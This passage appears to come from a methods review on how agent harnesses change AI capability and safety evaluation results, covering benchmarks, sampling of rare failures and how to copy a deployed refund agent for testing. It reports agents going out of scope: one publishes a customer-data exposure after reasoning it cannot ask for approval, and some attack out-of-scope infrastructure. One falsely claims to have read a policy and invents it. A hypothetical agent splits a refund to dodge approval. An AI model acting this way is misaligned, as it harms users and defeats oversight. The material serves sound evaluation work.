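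The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in a harness called Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly all of them requests to read a file. Other models in Goose read files through the shell. A tester who had used only Goose would have concluded that Qwen3.8-27B was bad at office work, although part of its problem was that it had trouble opening the documents.

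Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. He published his hypotheses in advance. He gave each model three attempts at 139 questions in three harnesses: a simple loop, one with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the three-role harness.

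The 28-point gap can't be attributed to the harness's structure alone, because the simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. The gap also excludes many attempts in the structured harnesses that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's API. Counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The two structured harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them gives a cleaner measure of the effect of structure. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with the full plan and 75% with the three roles. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, but Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap on those questions. He switched off the models' built-in reasoning throughout, which may have made an explicit plan more valuable than it would be to ordinary users.

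### Where product harnesses made no difference

METR found no advantage for the leading products in February 2026. It mostly uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe, to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every step, several others propose actions, more copies rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action runs.

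METR found no statistically significant advantage from running models in Claude Code or Codex, although many people expect these harnesses to do better because their developers have put so much work into them. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its own task suite and compared the results with earlier runs in ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

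METR looked for ways the test might have been unfair to the products. It read transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse, found that the scoring had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored them. It also noticed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still improving near the end of its 8-million-token budget. Raising the budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

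METR has tested the products that programmers use, though critics say it hasn't and therefore understates what AI can do. Besides the February comparison, it had run Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement in any of them. The criticism is stronger as a point about how people work. METR's agents work alone, whereas programmers often check on Claude Code and Codex and correct them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. METR's finding therefore applies to unattended work, and is weak evidence of what a programmer and an agent can do together.

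The coin-toss result means the test didn't find a gap, but a moderate one could still exist. METR also describes its connections to the two products as rough, and it tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version specialised for coding.

Liu and Han do set such a limit. Across four models and a much larger set of tasks, Claude Code, a commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, the research agent with 100 lines of Python, differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Cost varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks.

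Some pairings of harness and model were exceptions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that hit a length limit. That happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A harness chosen for its results with one model can easily be a poor choice for another.

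### How much harnesses matter overall

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to answer this with HAL's data on 18 models and eight benchmarks. After accounting for the benchmark and the cost of each run, they found that the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, a different harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so that saving equals roughly two years of progress.

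These figures seem to contradict Liu and Han because the two studies compared different kinds of harness. Most harnesses in HAL's data were built for a single benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues compared them with one general-purpose harness. They acknowledge that a weaker baseline would have made the specialized harnesses look even better. Liu and Han compared three current coding agents, all of which give the model a shell and enough room for most tasks.

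Several of the large gaps arose because one of the harnesses stopped the model from working. The context filled up, the reply hit a limit, or the model couldn't find a tool for reading files. Once a harness removes such obstacles, further engineering seems to add much less. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found this for machine-learning tasks, where giving the model a coding-agent environment made the largest difference and extra machinery added nothing significant. CORE-Bench is the main exception. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points lower with CORE-Agent than with another harness, even though CORE-Agent was built for that benchmark.

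### When a generic harness is good enough

A generic harness is enough to show that a model can do something, because one genuine success proves it. It is also a reasonable default for measuring capability on tasks that fit comfortably in the context window, provided it gives the model a shell and a generous budget. Testers should still run a sample of tasks in the product, with reruns, because it is hard to predict how well a model will work with a particular harness.

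A low score in one harness is not enough to show that a model can't do something. The risk of false reassurance is greatest for long tasks in a harness without compaction, for models whose developers trained them in a different harness, and for models that keep calling tools that don't exist. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best score when the aim is to find a system's maximum capability. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so testers should rerun the harness that produced it and report the new result.

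A score from one harness and one token budget is only a lower bound on capability, since a capable user could build a better harness or allow more tokens. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was at 100 million tokens in AISI's ranges, the true figure must be higher than the score, apart from sampling error and successes that exploit a flaw in the test. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the token limit, models would succeed at hacking tasks so often that AISI could no longer calculate its time-horizon estimates reliably.

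A flat curve is better evidence that a score is near the ceiling, but only for the harness that produced it. Without compaction, a run ends when the context is full, so extra tokens stop raising the score even if the model could have gone further. To argue that a score is near the model's ceiling, testers need to show that neither a larger budget nor a better harness raises it.

Low success rates need the same caution, because users can try again. In AISI's latest tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In practice, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and lower those odds. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the cost of one attempt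 divided by the probability of success, so for Cooling Tower it is a little over three times the cost of one attempt.

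## Measuring how much the harness changes how safely a model behaves

A poor harness usually lowers a capability score. Its effect on a safety score is harder to predict, because a harness can give an agent both new ways to cause harm and instructions that discourage harm. Some researchers have measured these effects by running standard safety questions through simple harnesses, while others have run agents on risky tasks in the harnesses people actually use.

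### Safety questions in simple harnesses

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same questions, both directly through the API and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a passage doesn't contain the answer. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. A sycophancy set checks whether the model agrees with an opinion because the user holds it. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. A model does well by refusing only the harmful ones.

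The first harness is ReAct, the same kind of plain loop that METR uses, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model points out anything it finds unsafe, biased or false in the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise once. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls (the "workers") answer them, and a final call combines the results.

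Before collecting the data, Gringras published his hypotheses and the margin, ±2 percentage points, within which he would treat a harness as equivalent to a direct call.

Called directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent harness. Both drops were statistically significant but well inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure per 14 questions.

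"Safe" means something different on each benchmark, so the 7.3-point drop in the pooled score does not measure a rise in dangerous conduct. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%, which alone would lower the pooled score by about six points. Much of the decline therefore consists of wrong answers to factual questions. BBQ scores also fell, sycophancy scores barely changed, and the score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points.

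### How map-reduce lowered the scores

Suppose a test item describes an older and a younger job applicant and asks which of them is bad with computers. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the safe choice is "cannot be determined". In the map-reduce harness, the model first writes sub-questions, such as what the passage reveals about each applicant. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, without the answer options, so nothing indicates to it that "cannot be determined" is acceptable. The final call has the full question, but it builds its answer from what the workers wrote.

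Gringras logged the prompts in a sample of runs to see which ones included the options. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts for the splitting step (some questions had none) but in only 8 of the 423 prompts to workers. He then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five of the models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
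|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, which may also have helped. The missing options probably explain much, but not all, of the loss on these two benchmarks.

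In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. The open-ended form raised the safe rate from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form but Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

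Part of the format effect may come from the scoring. A program checked multiple-choice answers against a key, while another model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would produce some of the gap.

Open questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while losing the options in map-reduce lowered them, but the two setups also differed in other ways. In the format experiment, every call received the whole question, and the judge read the answer as written. In map-reduce, the workers answered fragments of the question, and the final call had to turn their answers into one of the options.

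A typical bare-model safety test also differs from real use in format. It uses multiple-choice questions, which people seldom give a coding agent.

### Opposite effects on different models

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, which would have misled a developer about both Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. The share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when it answered directly to 32.2% with map-reduce. Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

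Gringras looked for a cause after seeing the results. Some of the sub-questions the models wrote repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Opus 4.6 did this on about half the questions and Llama 4 on about a quarter. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions included such a detail and 60.3% when they didn't. Repeating these details plausibly made the answers more sycophantic, but the questions that led models to repeat them may have been the ones that already invited more agreement.

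A follow-up experiment is more informative because it changed only the wording of the harness's instructions. Gringras ran 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls. With neutral instructions, accuracy changed by at most 4 points in any model. When the instructions pressed the model to look for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points in Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points in Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss was on questions whose passage contained the answer, where models replied "unknown" more often. A similar chain that pressed models to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by as much as 18.7 points.

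The critic in the multi-agent harness had a similar effect. The pooled score fell by less than a point, but accuracy on BBQ questions with a definite answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Such excessive caution would annoy users more than endanger them, but a tester who looked only at the pooled score would have missed it.

These results are good evidence for testing each combination of model and harness that developers plan to deploy. They don't support the broader claim that harnesses make models less safe, because two of the three harnesses made almost no difference on average and the third lowered scores largely by damaging the questions. Gringras also calculates that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Harness tests are still worthwhile because the 0.5% figure averages over effects in opposite directions.

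All three were generic research harnesses, and ReAct rarely acted as an agent. Only about a quarter of its runs used a tool, and the rest ended after a single call to the model, much like a direct call. A small check on a real framework, LangChain, also suggests that the map-reduce result depends on the harness's implementation. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers also received the original question lost 4 points, or two questions.

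Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which may have biased the results. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3. A more basic limit is that the models had no files to delete or systems to break into in these benchmarks.

### A hundredfold drop with the production harness

The hundredfold drop that Gertler and colleagues mention comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after a security incident during its cyber evaluations in July. OpenAI had built a new evaluation to measure a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the scope of its task. The evaluation uses ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws.

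In preliminary experiments, this propensity could drop to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with the production Codex harness and system prompt. The baseline came from runs with the lightweight, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. This effect is far larger than any in Gringras's results.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because the system prompt changed too. OpenAI says its Codex prompts encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and Gringras's follow-up experiment shows that changing the instructions alone can greatly alter a model's answers. The prompt may account for most of the hundredfold drop or very little of it.

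Testers could separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt by running the same tasks with every combination of generic and production harness and prompt. Suppose the rate of unsafe behavior was 5% with the generic harness and prompt, 0.1% with the production prompt in the generic harness, and 0.05% with both production parts. The prompt alone would have cut the rate fiftyfold, and adding the production harness would have halved what remained. Evaluators could then get close to the production rate by copying the production prompt into their own harness. If the production prompt did little by itself, they would need to test the product itself.

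The finding also comes from a single evaluation in which the assigned task is to break into software, so it doesn't show how the Codex harness affects the rate of other failures, such as deleting a user's files or misreporting test results. OpenAI states the finding as a ratio, and the wording "can drop" doesn't specify how consistently the drop occurs.

Nor does it say anything reassuring about internal use without that harness, for which the baseline rate is the better guide.

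### How many runs a rare failure needs

A large drop in the rate of a failure also makes the failure harder to measure. The rough rule of 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure of probability p comes from the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs, which is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose an agent goes outside its assigned scope in 5% of runs in a research harness and 0.05% of runs in the production harness. The formula gives 59 runs for the research harness and 5,990 for the production harness. At three minutes a run, the research harness needs about three hours of machine time and the production harness about 300.

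A tester who moved to the production harness but kept to 59 runs would see no failures 97% of the time. But 59 clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 5%, which was the rate in the research harness. The result would be weak evidence that the rate is lower in the production harness, let alone a hundred times lower.

Six thousand runs would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since they would produce about three failures on average. Twenty thousand would produce about ten, and the 95% interval would still range from about half the measured rate to nearly twice it.

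The lower rate is still worth measuring, because a rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 failures in a million tasks of this kind.

Testers can reduce the number of production runs they need by first using the research harness to find tasks that provoke the failure, then running mostly those tasks in the production harness. The resulting failure rate applies only to the selected tasks, so testers can't report it as the rate in ordinary use. They should also run some other tasks in the production harness, because it may cause failures that never occur in the research harness.

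### Risky tasks in real agent harnesses

Three benchmarks from 2026 let agents take actions in harnesses closer to those people use. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of the three for comparing harnesses. It tested 11 models in five coding harnesses: Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and Pi. It excluded GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex, because each harness discards the other family's saved reasoning between steps. The benchmark covered the remaining 51 combinations in 86,496 runs.

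Each of the 212 tasks is a piece of programming work with a built-in risk. In some, the user asks for something prohibited. In others, a file, a search result or the output of a command contains misleading instructions. Programs then check for actual damage, for instance whether a fake password reached an outside server. This catches harm that a reader of the transcript could miss, such as a software package that silently sends out credentials while it installs.

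Feng and colleagues also accounted for the fact that an incompetent agent can look safe. They paired every risky task with a harmless one that requires much the same work, and a risky task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes the harmless one in all four attempts. The agent then gets four attempts at the risky task, which counts as harmful if any attempt causes damage. The table gives the percentage of tasks that counted as harmful for six of the models.

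| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 89.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | – | 63.6 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 42.7 | 77.0 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | 20.9 | – | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

These figures are higher than the rate per run, because a task counts as harmful if even one of its four runs causes damage. For Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a score of 20.9% could mean that 5% to 21% of individual runs caused damage.

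GLM-5.3 completed the twins of 204 tasks in each of two harnesses, the research harness mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so it was equally competent in both. But it caused harm on 58 of those tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 157 in Codex. Testing it only in mini-SWE-agent would have badly underestimated the risk of running it in Codex.

Across all the models, moving from a research harness to a product didn't have a consistent effect. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code had a lower harm rate for seven of the nine models that ran in both, while Codex had a higher one for six of nine. Most of these differences were only a few points.

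Feng and colleagues switched off many of the products' protections. Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox. The scores therefore reflect the products' loops, tools and instructions without those protections. They may be a fair guide to unattended runs with the same settings, but they probably overstate the harm to a user who reviews each risky command.

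The transcripts suggest that rates are higher in Codex partly because its instructions tell the agent to keep working until it has fully resolved the request, an instruction that mini-SWE-agent and Pi lack. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that it couldn't ask for confirmation, because the approval policy was "never" and it had instructions to work autonomously. It made the change and published the release, although in another run with the same model and harness, the agent stopped.

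The test configuration set the approval policy to "never", which removed a safeguard and also changed what the model read about its situation. With approvals on, the model might have asked for approval. Testers who disable a protection should check whether the change appears in what the model reads.

The Codex results and OpenAI's hundredfold drop come from tests that measured different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI counted attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure during hacking exercises, and compared the production setup with a generic prompt. Feng and colleagues counted many kinds of damage during programming work, with approvals turned off, and mostly in models from other developers. The same harness could plausibly reduce one kind of failure and increase another. A developer who cites a harness as a safeguard needs to say which failure it prevents and for which model.

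V³AST-Bench also supports including files and web pages in a safety test. Ten of the 11 models caused harm more often when the risk was in material they came across than when the user directly asked for something harmful. The benchmark tested the two kinds of risk with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But a bare-model test that consists only of a user's request can't detect risks in material the model comes across.

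### Whether the harness matters more for stronger models

Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. They count two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, as weaker and the other nine as stronger. In the three harnesses that ran every model, the stronger models were more likely than the weaker ones to cause harm on a task in one harness but not in another. The weaker models caused harm on most tasks whichever harness they used.

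The overall harm rates don't show the same pattern. Across those three harnesses, the gap between a model's best and worst rates averages about 10 points for the two weaker models and 8 points for the nine stronger ones. The finding is about which tasks go wrong, and it may partly reflect how often each model fails. A model that fails on nearly every task has less room to differ between harnesses than one that fails on half. Chance also adds variation, because a task that goes wrong in a quarter of runs will sometimes look safe in one harness and harmful in another. Comparing reruns in the same harness, as Liu and Han did for capability, would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

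In a related test, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The models made 84,600 attempts in five harnesses, which were Claude Code, Codex, Pi and the personal assistants Hermes and OpenClaw. A typical model's scores differed by 8.3 points between its best and worst harness, compared with 47.9 points between the best and worst model in a typical harness.

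Among the five best models, those figures were 9.6 points for the harness and 7.9 for the model. The harness effect was hardly larger, but these models differed less from one another, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed 64.7% of attempts in Codex and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.3-point gap is larger than the gap between its average and the fifth-best model's.

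ShellBench scores, however, combine correctness and safety. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement for both, such as keeping private information out of an email. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue, but 518 failed solely because they didn't name the files they had relied on. A lower pass rate in one harness may therefore be unrelated to harm. Koc and colleagues' results at best indirectly support the idea that safety depends more on the harness in stronger models.

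### Violations during long runs and between agents

A check of the final files can miss violations that happen before the agent reaches a correct result. An agent might read a confidential record it had no permission to open, then produce exactly the report the user wanted. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to catch such violations by auditing the whole run. Their benchmark has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and legal work, and they used it to evaluate ten harness configurations.

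Each task comes with hidden rules on which tools and records each agent may use and what it may tell the others. On average, a task's rules list 8.5 useful tool permissions and 27.9 forbidden ones, so an agent has many chances to overstep. The framework logs every tool call, record access and message, and compares them with the rules after the run ends. For half the tasks, Liu and colleagues also created disturbed versions with planted instructions, ambiguous goals or tool errors.

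In the study, violations accumulated as runs grew longer, and finishing a task was a poor guide to whether the agent had followed the rules. Most violations involved access to records or the passing of information between agents. Short tests with a single agent would therefore tend to miss much of what goes wrong in longer jobs with several agents.

In HarnessAudit, using several agents increased the opportunities for violations, whereas Gringras's multi-agent harness hardly changed the pooled score. HarnessAudit's agents have different roles and permissions, so one can leak a medical record to another that isn't allowed to see it. Gringras's second agent only criticised an answer, and neither agent held anything the other wasn't supposed to see. A test of a multi-agent product needs to reproduce the product's separate permissions, since adding a second model alone wouldn't create the risk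 of such leaks.

HarnessAudit's overall score is less useful for estimating harm. It multiplies rule-keeping by a weighted average of three other scores:

score = adherence × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

An agent that gets 0.5 for adherence and perfect marks for everything else scores 0.5 overall. So does an agent that keeps every rule but gets 0.5 for everything else. The first may be dangerous, while the second is mostly unhelpful, so testers comparing harnesses should look at adherence separately.

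### Which way a reduced test errs

The directions in the table apply only when everything else stays the same. Most reduced tests make several changes at once, and the resulting errors can point in opposite directions, but testers can't assume that they cancel.

| What the test leaves out or changes | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and write access | Understates risk | The agent can't take the harmful action |
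| Files, web pages and command output | Understates risk | Ten of 11 models caused more harm when the risk was in such material, as Feng and colleagues found |
| Long runs | Understates risk | Violations accumulate over a run, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Other agents with their own permissions | Understates risk | Agents have nobody to leak information to |
| A check that the agent can do the ordinary task | Understates risk | Failure to do anything looks like good conduct |
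| Enough runs for a rare failure | Usually understates risk | At a rate of 0.05%, 59 runs show no failures 97% of the time |
| Approval prompts, monitors and sandboxing | Overstates risk for users who keep them on | Nothing blocks the harmful action |
| The production harness and a system prompt that sets limits | Probably overstates risk, for some failures | OpenAI measured a drop of more than a hundredfold, in one evaluation |
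| Open-ended requests, replaced by multiple choice | Uncertain | Gringras measured lower safety scores in multiple choice on three benchmarks, but the scoring method also changed |
| One harness, replaced by another with the same protections | No predictable direction | GLM-5.3 caused far more harm in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.8 caused less in Claude Code |
| Realistic situations | No predictable direction | An agent that suspects a test may become more cautious or more intent on finishing |

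## Listing and reproducing the parts of the deployed agent

To build a test copy of a deployed agent, testers first need a list of its parts. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, and include a component only if it appears in many systems, can fail separately from the others, and could plausibly change the agent's abilities, safety, cost or ease of auditing.

Consider an online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds (the shop and its numbers are fictional). The shop wants to know how often the agent pays refunds that its policy forbids. It would list these components:

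- Orchestration and planning: how the agent divides up a job and when it stops. One agent handles each chat and passes suspected fraud to an employee.
- Context and memory: what the model can read at each step, and what carries over between sessions. The agent reads the current chat and notes from the customer's earlier ones.
- Tool and action interfaces: what the agent can do. It can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails.
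- Operational knowledge: standing instructions and procedures. The shop has a system prompt and a refund policy.
- Sandboxing: technical limits on the files, networks and programs the agent can reach. The agent can connect only to the shop's database, its email server and the company that processes its payments.
- Permissions: which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Refunds up to $100 go through automatically, and larger ones need an employee's approval.
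- Verification and observability: checks on the agent's work, and records of it. A program confirms that each refund matches a real order, and the shop logs every tool call.
- Runtime: retries, time limits and resuming. The harness retries failed calls, and customers can come back to a chat later.

The shop should add three more entries: safeguards that other companies run, the model's reasoning setting (how much it thinks before acting) and the budget. Gertler and colleagues drew their evidence from coding agents and treat the list as a hypothesis for other kinds of agents, so it may miss something important in a customer-service agent.

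Testers who build these parts differently can get very different results. In *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), the institute and its Korean counterpart tested the same three models on the same 11 scenarios, but each built its own setup. The strongest model completed the job correctly and without mishandling data in 39% of runs in Singapore's setup and 8% in Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in the setups and harnesses. The models ranked in the same order in both, so the ranking was more reliable than the rates.

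A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List every part of the live system, with its version and settings.
2. Copy unchanged whatever can run safely in a test.
3. Build substitutes for the rest, such as a stand-in for the payment company.
4. Give each substitute and its original the same inputs, and compare what comes back.
5. Write down each remaining difference and the conclusion it rules out.

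For the second step, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with all the relevant tools, services and filters in place. Evaluators can use an API if it belongs to the finished application and not just to the model.

### The loop, memory and instructions

A test harness reproduces the orchestration best by running the same version of the code as production. Besides planning, orchestration can affect whether an agent asks the user for information. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in a simple loop and in four harnesses that people use. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol needed a detail that only the user knew. It asked the user when run in the simple loop, but in the personal assistant OpenClaw it made more than 150 tool calls searching the user's apps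 for the answer. A refund agent that searches when it should ask might choose the wrong order.

An outside tester without the production code may have to rebuild the loop from the product's documentation or recorded requests. This is acceptable if, on similar requests, the rebuilt agent asks questions, makes tool calls and hands over chats about as often as the live one. These rates are easy to compare because nobody has to judge the answers, and if they differ a lot, the rebuilt loop is probably wrong.

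The shop can fill the agent's memory with realistic notes, save a snapshot and restore it before each run. This satisfies two recommendations that seem to conflict. The Singapore guidance recommends including earlier interactions that may influence the agent. Anthropic's guide to evaluations recommends starting every trial clean, because in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by earlier trials.

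Tests that run the agent with an empty memory miss errors caused by acting on old notes, such as "always refund this customer". Testers can check that the memory works by planting a note that should change the agent's behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, the memory probably isn't reaching the model.

The timing of a session can matter too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that affected Claude Code for about two weeks in March and April 2026. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the harness discarded all but the latest block of the model's reasoning on every later turn. Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. A test chat without a break would never trigger it. The shop's customers leave chats and come back, so some test chats should include a long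 pause.

Operational knowledge is easy to copy, and testers should copy it word for word. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. A tester's paraphrase could easily change the prompt more than that one line did. Testers should also keep each instruction in the same place, since a model may treat a rule in the system prompt differently from the same rule in a user's message.

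Gertler and colleagues point out that the model reads such instructions as text, but the harness does not enforce them. If the shop's $100 limit exists only in the prompt, the test copy's refund tool must not enforce it either. Otherwise the agent will appear to respect a limit that it had no way to break.

A missing policy file can be hard to spot, because the agent may carry on without it. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, one agent got an error when it tried to read a data-sharing policy. It said it had read the file, then invented a policy and followed it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case from live use, in which Air Canada had to answer for a refund policy that its assistant made up. When a test agent cites a rule that doesn't exist, testers should first check whether the real rules reached it; if they did, the agent is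 at fault.

### Permissions and sandboxing need separate copies

Permissions and sandboxing both restrict the agent, but Gertler and colleagues keep them separate rather than reproducing them as a single layer of security, because either can fail while the other works.

Suppose the agent splits a forbidden $300 refund into three $100 refunds, each small enough to go through without approval. The sandbox is working as intended, since the agent is supposed to be able to reach the payment company. Now suppose a flaw lets the agent run a program that connects to the shop's accounting server. That is a sandbox failure, and the approval rule can't stop it because the rule applies only to the refund tool.

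A common shortcut is to put the agent in a sealed container and switch off approvals. Without approvals, the test would overstate how often large refunds go through, and the sealed container would hide any weakness in the live sandbox. Switching off approvals may also change what the model reads about its situation, as in Feng and colleagues' Codex runs.

The shop should instead copy the live permission rules and sandbox settings, then put the test's own isolation around both. The Singapore guidance calls for enough isolation to keep tests from affecting live systems. Testers should log this outer isolation separately. If it stops a connection that the live sandbox would have allowed, they should not count the connection as blocked by the product, because the attempt might have succeeded in production.

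The test also needs a substitute for the employee who approves large refunds. A script that follows the written policy can test how the agent reacts to approvals and refusals, but not how carefully a busy person reads the requests. The clearest sign that the agent's permissions were copied incorrectly is an approval rate far from the one in the live logs. For example, if employees approve 50 refunds a day but the test agent never asks for approval, something is missing from the copy.

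### What a simulated tool leaves out

The tools are usually the hardest part to copy, because real ones move money and send messages. The most faithful substitute is the real software running on invented data. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the full report of the Singapore–Korea exercise, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe running local copies of a database, a blog and the code-hosting system GitLab. They included files and history unrelated to the task, so the agent had to choose what to read. They couldn't reproduce Slack well enough locally, so they connected the agent to a real Slack workspace, where real people could see its messages.

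The shop can run its own order software this way, but probably not the payment company's. For that it needs a mock, a program that imitates the service. A good mock keeps its own records, so that a refunded order still shows as refunded when the agent checks it again. Yang and colleagues used the documentation of 35 services to build mocks with 809 tools in total, then checked them with 33,000 automated tests. Tests like these can show that a mock matches the documentation, but the real service may behave in ways the documentation doesn't mention.

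Errors are a typical example. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server returned its own codes and formats. To check a better simulator, the researchers took 50 recorded interactions with the office software Lark, half of them failures. They restored the service's state from before each interaction and compared the simulated reply with the real one. The shop could do the same with recorded refunds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists six things to compare: format, facts, whether the tool carried out the request correctly, consistency with earlier replies, edge cases such as empty results, and completeness.

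Recorded replies can also replace the tool altogether. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) stores replies from real tools and looks for a match when the agent makes a call. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. But if a call differs in meaning from every similar one on record, the agent gets an error. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because a harmful call, such as a refund to a stranger's account, is unlikely to be on record and so would return an error.

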